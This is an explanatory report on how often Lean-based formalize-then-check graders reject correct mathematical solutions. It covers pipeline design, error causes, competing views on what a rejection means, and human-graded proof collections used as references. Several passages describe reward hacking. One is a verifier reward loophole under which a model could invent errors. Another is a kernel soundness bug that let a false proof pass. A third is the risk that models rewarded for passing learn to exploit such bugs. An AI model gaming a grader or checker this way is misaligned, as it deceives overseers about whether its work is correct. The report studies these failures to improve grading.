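# How often Lean-based grading rejects correct mathematical solutions: measuring false negatives against expert human grading

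## How a formalize-then-check grader works and what its false negatives are

A formalize-then-check grader translates a mathematical solution from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and accepts the solution only if the check succeeds. Researchers use such graders to pick the best of several answers from a language model, to give students feedback on their proofs, or to reward a model during training. A passed check is strong evidence that the Lean translation is correct. A failed check is harder to interpret, because a wrong solution is only one possible cause. A false negative occurs when the grader rejects a solution that experts judge correct.

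### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs for a machine to check. A small component, the kernel, does the checking. According to Lean's reference manual, its only job is to test finished proofs against the rules of Lean's logic. People rarely write proofs in the low-level form that the kernel needs. They write tactics, short commands such as "rewrite with this equation", and each tactic builds a piece of the low-level proof. Because the kernel checks every piece, a bug in a tactic can make a good proof fail but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

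Lean elaborates the user's text before the kernel checks it. Elaboration fills in details that mathematical text leaves out, such as whether a and b in "a + b" are whole numbers, real numbers or matrices. It also translates the text into Lean's much simpler core language, as Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes in detail. Elaboration fails if a name does not exist or if the types do not fit, as when somebody adds a number to a set. A theorem statement that passes elaboration is well formed, but it may still be false or differ from the intended one.

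Lean itself includes little mathematics. Most definitions and theorems are in Mathlib, a library that volunteers maintain. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that Mathlib has over two million lines of code and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of the graduate curriculum. A new proof can cite anything in Mathlib, but something has to find the right theorems and combine them. A prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement automatically, a process called proof search. Some provers are tactics inside Lean. Many graders instead use language models, which keep writing candidate proofs until Lean accepts one or the budget runs out.

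### One correct solution, stage by stage

A student asked to show that the sum of two odd numbers is even might write, "Let the numbers be 2k + 1 and 2m + 1. Their sum is 2k + 2m + 2 = 2(k + m + 1), which is even." A human grader would give this solution full marks.

The pipeline starts with the problem. An autoformalizer, usually a language model, writes it as a Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
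    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce two natural numbers and the hypotheses that each is odd. The conclusion follows the colon after the brackets, and the proof follows the `:=`. Here the proof is only `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning, so a pipeline can test whether a statement elaborates before trying to prove it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, run this test and point out that it confirms only that the statement is well formed. The autoformalizer also translated the exercise's "numbers" as natural numbers, which excludes negative odd numbers. That doesn't affect this solution, but it might matter in another problem.

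Next the autoformalizer translates the argument and leaves holes where the solution gives no detail:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha                          -- a = 2 * k + 1
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb                          -- b = 2 * m + 1
  have h : a + b = 2 * (k + m + 1) := by sorry  -- the algebra
  exact ⟨k + m + 1, by sorry⟩                   -- "which is even"
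```

The two `obtain` lines unpack the definition of an odd number, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity* gives as a number equal to 2k + 1 for some k. The `have` line contains the solution's calculation.

Lean now compiles the text, but two gaps remain. The first is the algebra. The second is the step from 2(k + m + 1) to "even", which whoever wrote the solution would hardly see as a gap. It needs its own justification because Mathlib defines an even number as r + r, not as 2r. Mathlib's own proof of this theorem uses two rewriting steps for the same conversion.

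Proof search fills the gaps, and in this case a standard arithmetic tactic, `omega`, closes both at once. A grader could instead search Mathlib for the whole theorem. Chapov (2024) asked for help with exercises of this kind in *Lean for Discrete mathematics proofs*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. Ruben Van de Velde replied with Lean's search command `exact?`, which found the theorem already in Mathlib. Chapov could not use it, because he wanted formal proofs that followed what a student would write on paper. A grader that searched this way would accept the solution above, but it would also accept one whose intermediate steps made no sense.

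Finally, the kernel checks the completed proof, the pipeline confirms that no `sorry` is left, and the grader returns a reward of 1. The pipeline needs the `sorry` check because Lean treats the placeholder as a warning, not an error. Lin and colleagues search the proof text for `sorry` before they call Lean. Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends listing the axioms a theorem depends on, because any leftover `sorry` appears in that list.

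The strict version of the grader returns 0 if any stage fails, but not every system does. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used Lean's verdicts to select training data and recorded three outcomes: 1 when Lean verified every step, 0 when it refuted one, and "error" when the translation did not run. The system tried up to five times to repair a translation that did not run, which raised the share of translations that ran from 60% to 87%. A grader that made only one attempt and scored every error as 0 would have penalised many solutions only because the first translation was bad.

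### Three designs

The worked example translated a whole proof, but many systems check only the final answer. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025), an early one, turns a question and a proposed answer into a single Lean statement. Lin and colleagues use the example of some children sharing 12 candies so that each gets 4. If a model answers 3, the autoformalizer writes a statement that 3 is the answer, and a prover searches for its own proof of that statement without using the model's reasoning.

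*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides this design into four stages (extract the answer, translate, elaborate, search for a proof) and records how far each answer gets. An answer can end up unformalized, ill-typed, timed out, well formed but unproved, or proved. Only a proof counts in the answer's favour, and a correct answer can end with any of the other four outcomes. The design is of little use for the odd-numbers exercise, which has no answer apart from the proof.

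A whole-proof grader has to translate the argument as well as the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) describes this as substantially harder than translating statements alone. The translation must compile, and for grading it must also be faithful, meaning that it preserves what the text says, including its gaps and errors. For example, if a solution goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16, a faithful translation keeps the 16, and the step fails in Lean. A translation that changes the 16 to 14 without flagging it corrects an error that the grader should catch.

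The remaining design cuts the solution into steps and checks each one separately. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns every step into a small theorem. If a step transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one the conclusion. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, translated but not proved, or proved. Liu and colleagues expect some correct steps to fail, so instead of rejecting a solution at the first failure, they feed the sequence of states to a small neural network that outputs a score.

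*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter tool, built for a linear algebra course. It splits a student's proof into its smallest claims and writes each as a Lean lemma with `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover tries the lemmas one by one, and only if all of them succeed does an assembler test whether they together prove the theorem. One failed lemma therefore stops the whole proof. If each step of a correct ten-step proof passed with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the whole proof would pass with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so about 26% of such proofs would fail.

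Translating a whole proof at once is not clearly better than translating it step by step. *LeanTutor* (2026) compared the two approaches, giving the translator the course staff's solution in both. Whole-proof translation succeeded on 26.7% of correct proofs and step-by-step translation on 18.0%, with margins of error of 7.0 and 6.1 percentage points, so the gap could be chance. On incorrect proofs, step-by-step translation did better, at 30.1% against 21.9%. These success rates are probably out of date, since Taylor describes translation into Lean as far from trivial in February 2026 and dramatically better nine months later.

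### The four outcomes and their rates

Counting false negatives requires a verdict from outside the pipeline. This expert reference consists of human grades and the rubric and pass mark used to convert them to "correct" or "incorrect". Each solution then falls into one of four cells, depending on the pipeline's verdict and the expert verdict. The counts below are invented for a batch of 200 solutions.

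| | Pipeline accepts | Pipeline rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: correct** | 60 | 20 (false negatives) | 80 |
| **Experts: incorrect** | 6 (false acceptances) | 114 | 120 |
| **Total** | 66 | 134 | 200 |

The false-negative rate is the share of expert-correct solutions that the pipeline rejects:

P(rejected | expert-correct) = 20 / 80 = 25%.

The false-acceptance rate is the share of expert-incorrect solutions that it accepts:

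P(accepted | expert-incorrect) = 6 / 120 = 5%.

It is easy to confuse the false-negative rate with the share of rejected solutions that were correct, P(expert-correct | rejected). In this batch that share is 20 / 134, or about 15%. The two numbers have the same numerator and different denominators, and they can move independently. Give the same pipeline 200 solutions from a stronger model, of which experts judge 180 correct:

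| | Pipeline accepts | Pipeline rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: correct** | 135 | 45 (false negatives) | 180 |
| **Experts: incorrect** | 1 (false acceptance) | 19 | 20 |
| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The false-negative rate is still 45 / 180 = 25%, and the false-acceptance rate is still 5%. But now 45 of the 64 rejected solutions were correct, about 70%. In general, if a fraction p of the solutions is correct, the false-negative rate is β and the false-acceptance rate is α, then

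P(expert-correct | rejected) = βp / (βp + (1 − α)(1 − p)).

The share of rejected solutions that are correct depends on p, and therefore on who wrote the solutions. If a grader's rejections turn out to include 70% correct solutions, we still need to know how many correct solutions the pipeline accepted to calculate the false-negative rate.

The tables also have no column for solutions that get no verdict. A strict grader gives 0 to a solution that never reaches a well-formed Lean statement, so that solution belongs in the "rejects" column. Some pipelines instead abstain and give no verdict. If 12 of the 20 false negatives in the smaller table were abstentions and an evaluator left them out, the false negative rate would fall from 25% to 8/68, about 12%, even though the pipeline had verified no additional solutions.

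### Four causes of loss

Missing library support means that Mathlib lacks a definition or theorem the solution relies on. Mathlib covers odd and even numbers well, but its coverage of some other fields has been less complete. In the thread that Chapov started, Chris Wong warned in 2024 of significant gaps in graphs, automata and matroids. A grader's own collection of lemmas can have similar gaps. Guo and colleagues built their collection around the expected solutions, so valid steps failed when a student took an uncommon route that it did not cover.

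An autoformalizer error occurs when the translator fails to produce usable Lean code from a solution that Lean and Mathlib could express. For example, the translator might write `IsOdd` where Mathlib has `Odd`, and elaboration fails because the name is unknown. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) separates these failures from translations that elaborate but have the wrong meaning, and describes 23 failed translations that succeeded on a retry.

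A statement mistranslation is a formal statement that elaborates in Lean but differs in meaning from the original problem or claim. If we drop the hypothesis `hb` from the theorem above, it still elaborates, but it now asserts that an odd number plus any number is even. That is false for 1 + 2, so no prover can prove it, and the grader rejects a correct solution. Mistranslation can also make the grader accept wrong answers. In the candies example of Lin and colleagues, the autoformalizer lost the condition that each child gets 4 and required only a divisor of 12, so Lean accepted 3 but would also have accepted 6.

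A prover timeout occurs when the formal statement is true and has the intended meaning, but the search runs out of time or attempts before it finds a proof. The designer chooses the budget; Lin and colleagues, for instance, stop after eight prover calls per problem. A timeout can look the same as a mistranslation in the pipeline's log, since both leave a well-formed statement without a proof. Someone usually has to read the statement to tell them apart.

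## Three views of what a Lean rejection means

People who build and study these graders disagree about what to do with a rejection. Some treat it as inconclusive. Others expect translation and proof search to improve until correct solutions rarely fail, and want people to check only the formal statement. A third group would grade without Lean and train a model to read the proof as written.

### A failed proof is no verdict

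Bourigault and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a missing proof is "a heterogeneous event, not a mathematical label". They want to separate three questions that a score of 0 combines: whether the answer is correct, whether the Lean statement represents it well, and whether the prover can settle that statement within its budget. When only the translation or the search has failed, a pipeline that records "wrong" is labeling the answer without evidence that it is incorrect.

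They back this with a short proof. For example, suppose a model samples 32 solutions to a problem, of which 20 end in 1/2 and 12 in 3/4. Lean proves the statement written for 3/4, and the statement for 1/2 fails to elaborate. The right answer may be 3/4, or it may be 1/2 if the autoformalizer dropped a condition when it translated 3/4 and Lean proved something true but irrelevant. The pipeline's log is the same in both cases, so nobody can certify 3/4 from the log alone. The system has to determine whether 1/2 is correct, assume it isn't, use outside information, or abstain.

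This depends on the risk of mistranslation. If the problem had only one answer and somebody had confirmed that the statement for 3/4 was faithful, the proof would rule out 1/2. The result is also about certainty, and Bourigault and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming that unresolved answers are usually correct. In the invented batch of 200 solutions above, experts judged 40% of all solutions correct but only 15% of the rejected ones, so a rejection was fairly good evidence of an error, although it did not prove one. "No verdict" therefore fairly describes a failed proof when nobody knows the pipeline's error rates, but it is too strong once someone has measured them.

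A pipeline can also try to prove the negation of each statement in Lean, which distinguishes statements that are refuted from those that are neither proved nor refuted. But a refutation shows only that the formal statement is false, and the translation may be wrong. For example, a prover could refute the odd-numbers theorem if the translation omitted `hb`, even though the student's proof is correct.

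The practical advice from this view is to abstain. Bourigault and colleagues warn that treating failed checks as errors can produce misleading training signals. They accept a Lean-backed answer only when enough of the candidate answers have a proof, a rule they calibrated on the competition problems of MATH-500. But a system that abstains on most solutions gives no feedback on them, and those solutions need another grader.

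### Judge the statement, not the proof

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, objects to grading informal proofs in the first place. He was responding to QEDBench, a benchmark that used more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading to measure how reliably models grade university-level proofs. The models turned out to be lenient and easily impressed by authoritative-looking typesetting. Miranda calls the benchmark careful and disputes only its premise, in four steps:

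1. Informal proofs don't need a judge. People turn to model judges because nobody can audit a long argument line by line, and once the argument is formal, nobody has to.
2. The obstacle is autoformalization, but only of the statement. Given a faithful formal theorem, an agent with Lean's tactics can write the proof, which is the more tractable task.
3. Lean then does all of the hard checking. Several model judges can be confidently wrong together, whereas the kernel is not a trained model with an opinion.
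4. That leaves a judge one job, which is to decide whether the formal statement means what people intended. A valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

The third step comes from an earlier post, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), which uses Fermat's Last Theorem as its example. Most people could never check the proof, which runs to hundreds of pages. But the theorem's statement is short, and once a person confirms that the Lean version is faithful to it, the Lean kernel can check the proof.

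Miranda does not discuss correct solutions that Lean rejects, but his argument implies that if the statement is faithful and the theorem is true, a failure only means that the agent hasn't found a proof yet. More search, a better model or a larger library should fix that, which makes false negatives an engineering problem.

The engineering has gone very well lately. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists what he and his collaborators formalized in the two or three weeks before October 4:

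| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two more regularity theorems for the same equations | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol on anomalous diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on the Navier–Stokes equations | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
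| A paper by Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher on homogenization | not given | 381,000 |

He had also finished two unpublished papers, one of which took more than a million lines. His method needs a server and a $200 subscription to a frontier model, or preferably two. One agent manages the project and maps which statements depend on which. The main theorems and key lemmas are stated in Lean first and then frozen, so the agents working under the manager, up to twelve at a time, can't change what they have to prove. A cheap model writes much of the Lean and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix its mistakes. Other mathematicians report similar success. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give a basic set of prompts that they say will formalize any paper under 150 pages that relies only on itself and Mathlib.

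This is strong evidence that the tools can now handle research mathematics. It does not give a false-negative rate, because Armstrong lists successes. His speed is also less impressive for grading than for research. The tools processed the 145-page paper at about 15 minutes a page with several agents running. At that pace, 10,000 one-page solutions in a training run would take about 2,500 hours, although short exercises that need no new definitions should go much faster.

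Miranda's second step, that the proof is the easier part, can be tested. In *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited the formal statements of 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. The agents received the informal proofs and had to formalize them. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and intermediate lemmas. That fits the engineering view, since models and people can write missing lemmas. But it also means much hard work can remain after somebody has supplied a faithful statement.

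A more serious problem with using this argument for grading is that a statement can be provable even when the submitted proof is wrong. On the odd-numbers exercise, a grader that followed Miranda's steps literally would confirm the statement, find the proof in Mathlib and pass every submission, including a blank page. Its false-negative rate would be zero and its false-acceptance rate 100%. Miranda's question is whether the theorem is true. That is the right question for new research and for problems where the formal statement contains the proposed answer, but a teacher who sets a proof exercise already knows that the theorem is true.

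Armstrong's work shows the same difference. For the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, he gave his agents several published proofs and told them to find the one most convenient to formalize, whereas a grader has to check the one proof it is given. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish producing some Lean proof of a fixed theorem from translating a whole text faithfully, which they consider much harder. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no program can do in every case. So no translator will always succeed. But this general result doesn't show how often translators fail on actual homework or competition solutions, which is what a false-negative rate measures.

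### Buzzard's tests for "checked in Lean"

After Miranda's fourth step, people still have to read a short statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, has shown how difficult that can be. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code, Buzzard responded with four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a web page whose makers applied the questions to their own Lean files, lists them: does the Lean statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel also accept it?

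Buzzard wrote these questions for people deciding whether to believe an accepted proof, but the first two also show how a correct proof can be rejected. His example for the first is a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct proof of the real theorem could therefore never pass.

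A mathematician who reads Lean would spot that mistake quickly, but other statements take far longer to check. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Even when the code is easy to check, it may not state the paper's main theorem. This was true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, though OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

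Whether Lean code compiles can depend on the computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. The proof compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A grader with too low a memory limit would have recorded it as a failure.

Most school and competition problems use definitions that Mathlib already has, so Miranda's short statement is realistic for them. Such a statement is often unrealistic for research, and hastily built libraries could make matters worse, because a wrong definition affects every statement that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with a large formalization effort but expect lasting damage if people do it badly. Sometimes even a careful reader can't settle what a statement means. The pipeline in *PaperFormalizer*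 (Blanchet, 2026) pauses for the paper's author to clarify any statement that has more than one reading, but an automatic grader has nobody to consult during a training run.

The questions about axioms and a second kernel bear on Miranda's trust in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, with no `sorry` in it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the file exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a minimal example. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a newer command that rechecks a proof with several kernels, one of which comes with a machine-checked proof of its consistency. Kernel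 bugs like this one cause false acceptances, so they hardly affect the false-negative rate, but they still matter in training, where rewarding a model for passing encourages it to find them.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole programme and describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution. Nearly fifty years ago, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. A more limited version of this argument applies to grading. If an expert's mark partly reflects whether a reader can follow the proof, a Lean check does not measure the same thing.

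### Read the proof as written

A grader that reads the informal proof does not need to translate it into Lean. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that people can find errors in a proof without a reference solution, and that a proof is more likely to be valid when repeated careful checking finds no errors. They trained a language model to check proofs in this way. They regard Lean as reliable and expect better informal reasoning to help formal proof too.

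They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write candidate proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues it finds and predicts a score. If the expert's score is s and the prediction is s′, the verifier earns

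1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its output has the required format. Predicting 0.5 for a proof that deserved 1 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if the errors it describes do not exist, and a verifier that has learned to invent errors may well report them in correct proofs too. To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues also had experts score the quality of the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

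The verifier then provides the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also grades its own work, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model says it is worthless, but earns nothing if the model calls it perfect.

As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find and expert labels expensive, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported problem. If enough analyses give the lowest score and the meta-verifier confirms the problems they report, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training.

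The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, and the proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, so the verifier's approval is good evidence that a proof is correct. These results don't measure how many correct proofs the verifier rejected, because the experts graded only the highest-scoring ones. The verifier's rubric also denies a score of 1 to any solution that cites a result from a paper without proving it, although a human grader might accept the citation.

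*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) compared various models' verdicts with those of experts on 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 21% of the valid proofs and accepted 27% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4% of the valid proofs but accepted 62% of the invalid ones. Graders that read informal proofs evidently reject valid ones too, but for different reasons than Lean-based graders. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

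The same researchers trained their own verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations and a meta-verifier. Its error rates on 94 held-out proofs changed a great deal as they added ingredients:

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Trained on verdicts and analyses | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| With extra expert annotations | 43.2% | 20.2% |
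| With extra correct proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Accepts only if eight separate readings all accept | 20.6% | 15.0% |

The extra annotations came mostly from flawed proofs, because the researchers had sent experts the difficult cases. This made the verifier more likely to reject proofs, and its false-negative rate rose to 43%. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs brought the rate down to 19%. With 94 proofs, a difference of a few points could be chance, but a 24-point drop is too large to dismiss. The false-negative rate of a learned verifier depends heavily on the mix of correct and flawed proofs in its training data.

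Olympiad marking, with its scale from 0 to 7, is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 candidate solutions by putting errors into reference solutions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts reached 0.76. With standard prompting, models stayed below 0.70 even when they had the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. Because the researchers built their set around flawed proofs, it is a better test of missed errors than of wrongful rejections. Both groups tested older models than Armstrong was using by October, so current models may do better.

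Lean and a learned verifier can be combined. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean once, to label the steps of training proofs for a verifier that then reads proofs in ordinary language. But every learned verifier depends on its labels. If the experts who supplied them were too strict about omitted steps, the verifier will be too, and comparing it with those same experts won't reveal the error.

### The questions that divide them

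1. *Which human grades should we trust?* Every false-negative rate takes some set of grades as correct. Collections of graded solutions such as IMO-GradingBench exist, but experts disagree with one another, and somebody has to decide whether a proof with a small gap counts as correct.

2. *How high is the false-negative rate?* At 2%, hardly anyone would need to abstain. At 40%, the case for scoring every failure as 0 would be very weak. Neither Miranda's argument nor Armstrong's list of successes supplies a figure.

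3. *What does a rejection tell us?* Bourigault and colleagues are right that it proves nothing by itself. It can still be good evidence, depending on the pipeline's error rates and the share of correct solutions.

4. *Will the causes disappear?* Better models can write missing lemmas and search for longer. It is less clear that they can settle what an ambiguous problem was supposed to mean, and Miranda himself expects that part to remain.

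5. *Did Lean check the proof that was submitted?* A grader can avoid false negatives by finding its own proof or repairing the one it received. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true may not mind. A teacher would, and so would anyone training a model to reason correctly in ordinary language.

6. *What do the errors cost in training?* If a grader rejects correct solutions at random, the model gets a weaker signal and may simply learn more slowly. If it keeps rejecting the same kinds of solution, such as geometric arguments or proofs that skip routine algebra, the model may learn to avoid them even though nothing is wrong with them.

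## Which human grades can serve as the reference

A measured false-negative rate depends on the expert grades used as the reference as well as on the Lean pipeline. The evaluator has to choose a set of graded solutions and a pass mark, and allow for the experts' mistakes.

### Marks out of seven

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, markers give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7. A marking scheme for each problem lists the partial results that earn points. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) explains that a scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches, and few solutions fall completely outside it. Most solutions get 5–7 points because they essentially work, or 0–2 because they don't. The paper describes scores as "typically quite consistent" across markers, although markers still have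 to judge some things, such as whether the solver has justified a claim in enough detail.

For proofs written by AI models, the experts had a simpler guide with four ratings: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. They could still give any whole number. Middle scores are fairly common for such proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that experts gave 2 to 5 points to 122 of the 435 model-written proofs in ProofBench.

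Researchers use different pass marks. Grayzel accepts a proof that scores at least 6 out of 7, while Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, require all 7 points in their main results. Both used IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues' collection of 1,000 graded proofs. At Grayzel's pass mark, 341 of the 1,000 proofs count as correct. In Naik and colleagues' 200-proof subset, 60 proofs (30%) got full marks.

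The collection's labels could mislead an evaluator. Luong and colleagues sorted the marks into "correct" (7), "almost" (4–6), "partial" (1–3) and "incorrect" (0), and balanced the collection so the four groups are about equal in size. Anyone who treats "almost" as a pass would count about half the proofs as correct, including some with only 4 points.

The pass mark matters more for a Lean-based grader than for a human one. Luong and colleagues discuss a geometry proof that depends on a lemma that is false as stated, because the solver left out the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. The marker gave the proof 6 because the lemma is easy with that condition and the rest of the solution is complete. A faithful Lean translation would contain the false lemma, which no prover could prove, so the grader would reject the solution. That rejection is a false negative if the pass mark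 is 6, but correct if it is 7.

The false-negative rate depends on the pass mark. For example, if 300 proofs have 7 points and another 41 have 6, and a pipeline rejects 60 of the first group and 33 of the second, its false-negative rate is 60/300 = 20% with a pass mark of 7 and 93/341 = 27% with a pass mark of 6. A pass mark of 7 is better for the main figure, since a proof with 6 points may contain a real error that Lean should reject. The rate at 6 is also worth reporting, because the difference between the two rates comes from proofs that fell one point short.

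### Collections of graded proofs

IMO-GradingBench is the obvious place to start for olympiad problems. Its 1,000 graded proofs came from models that Google DeepMind was testing for the 2025 IMO. They cover only 30 problems, so their grades contain less information than 1,000 independent grades would. Luong and colleagues don't report how often two markers agreed on the same proof.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 272 university mathematics problems from ten fields, which produced more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 graders all had PhD-level training and worked only on problems from fields in which they had published. They gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof gets 0.9 if it has an oversight, such as missing a small edge case or not fully justifying a finer point, and 0.75 if it has a small but genuine error. The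 pass mark is 0.9, and 67.7% of the proofs pass.

Two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. The paper's main text does not report how often the first two agreed. Gonzalez and colleagues told graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach was unexpected, but they concede that the benchmark may still undercount unusual valid proofs. They also recorded a 0 whenever a model failed to return a proof after repeated attempts. Evaluators should drop those entries, because any pipeline will reject an empty submission, and including them would make its false-acceptance rate look lower than it is.

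*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on how often human graders agree. Its 13 judges, who had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and passed 43%. They could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and they flagged fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Some of the problems come from PutnamBench and also exist as formal statements, which an evaluator testing a Lean pipeline can use to separate failures in translating the problem from later failures.

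| Collection | Graded solutions | Graders | Scale | Share correct | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 on 30 problems | Olympiad experts | 0–7 | 34% at 6 or above | No figure |
| QEDBench | More than 1,300 on 272 problems | 48 with PhD-level training | Six steps, 0–1 | 68% at 0.9 or above | No figure in the main text; a third expert settles disputes |
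| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 on 1,010 problems | 13 olympiad contestants and finalists | Correct or incorrect | 43% | 90.4% on the tenth graded twice |
| Trojan-Bench(H) | 48 on 6 problems | Two experts | 0–7 | Built around flawed proofs | 58% identical, 85% within one point |

The last row is the set of deliberately damaged olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues published in 2026. Its 58% is not directly comparable with the corpus's 90.4%. Two markers who give a proof 6 and 7 disagree on the exact mark, but they agree that it passes if the pass mark is 6 and disagree if the pass mark is 7. An evaluator needs the agreement rate at the study's pass mark, which most papers don't report.

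Other sets from 2026 are smaller or more specialized. *FaithSieve* (2026) introduces proofs for 350 olympiad and 200 university problems, with expert labels for whether each proof is correct and where its first error occurs. The error labels let an evaluator check whether Lean stopped at the step that was actually wrong. However, the proofs are by GPT-4o, which is now very old, and current models may write quite differently. Guo and colleagues evaluated LeanSide with their own expert group and rubric.

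Official competition juries are attractive as a reference because they have no stake in the result. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the organizers of the Miklós Schweitzer contest, a Hungarian competition for undergraduates, accepted a set of AI solutions, and the jury graded them without knowing their source, but the contest has only ten problems. *Magenta* (2026) used an AI judge and one former medallist to grade its solutions to the 2026 IMO, so agreement between human graders can't be measured.

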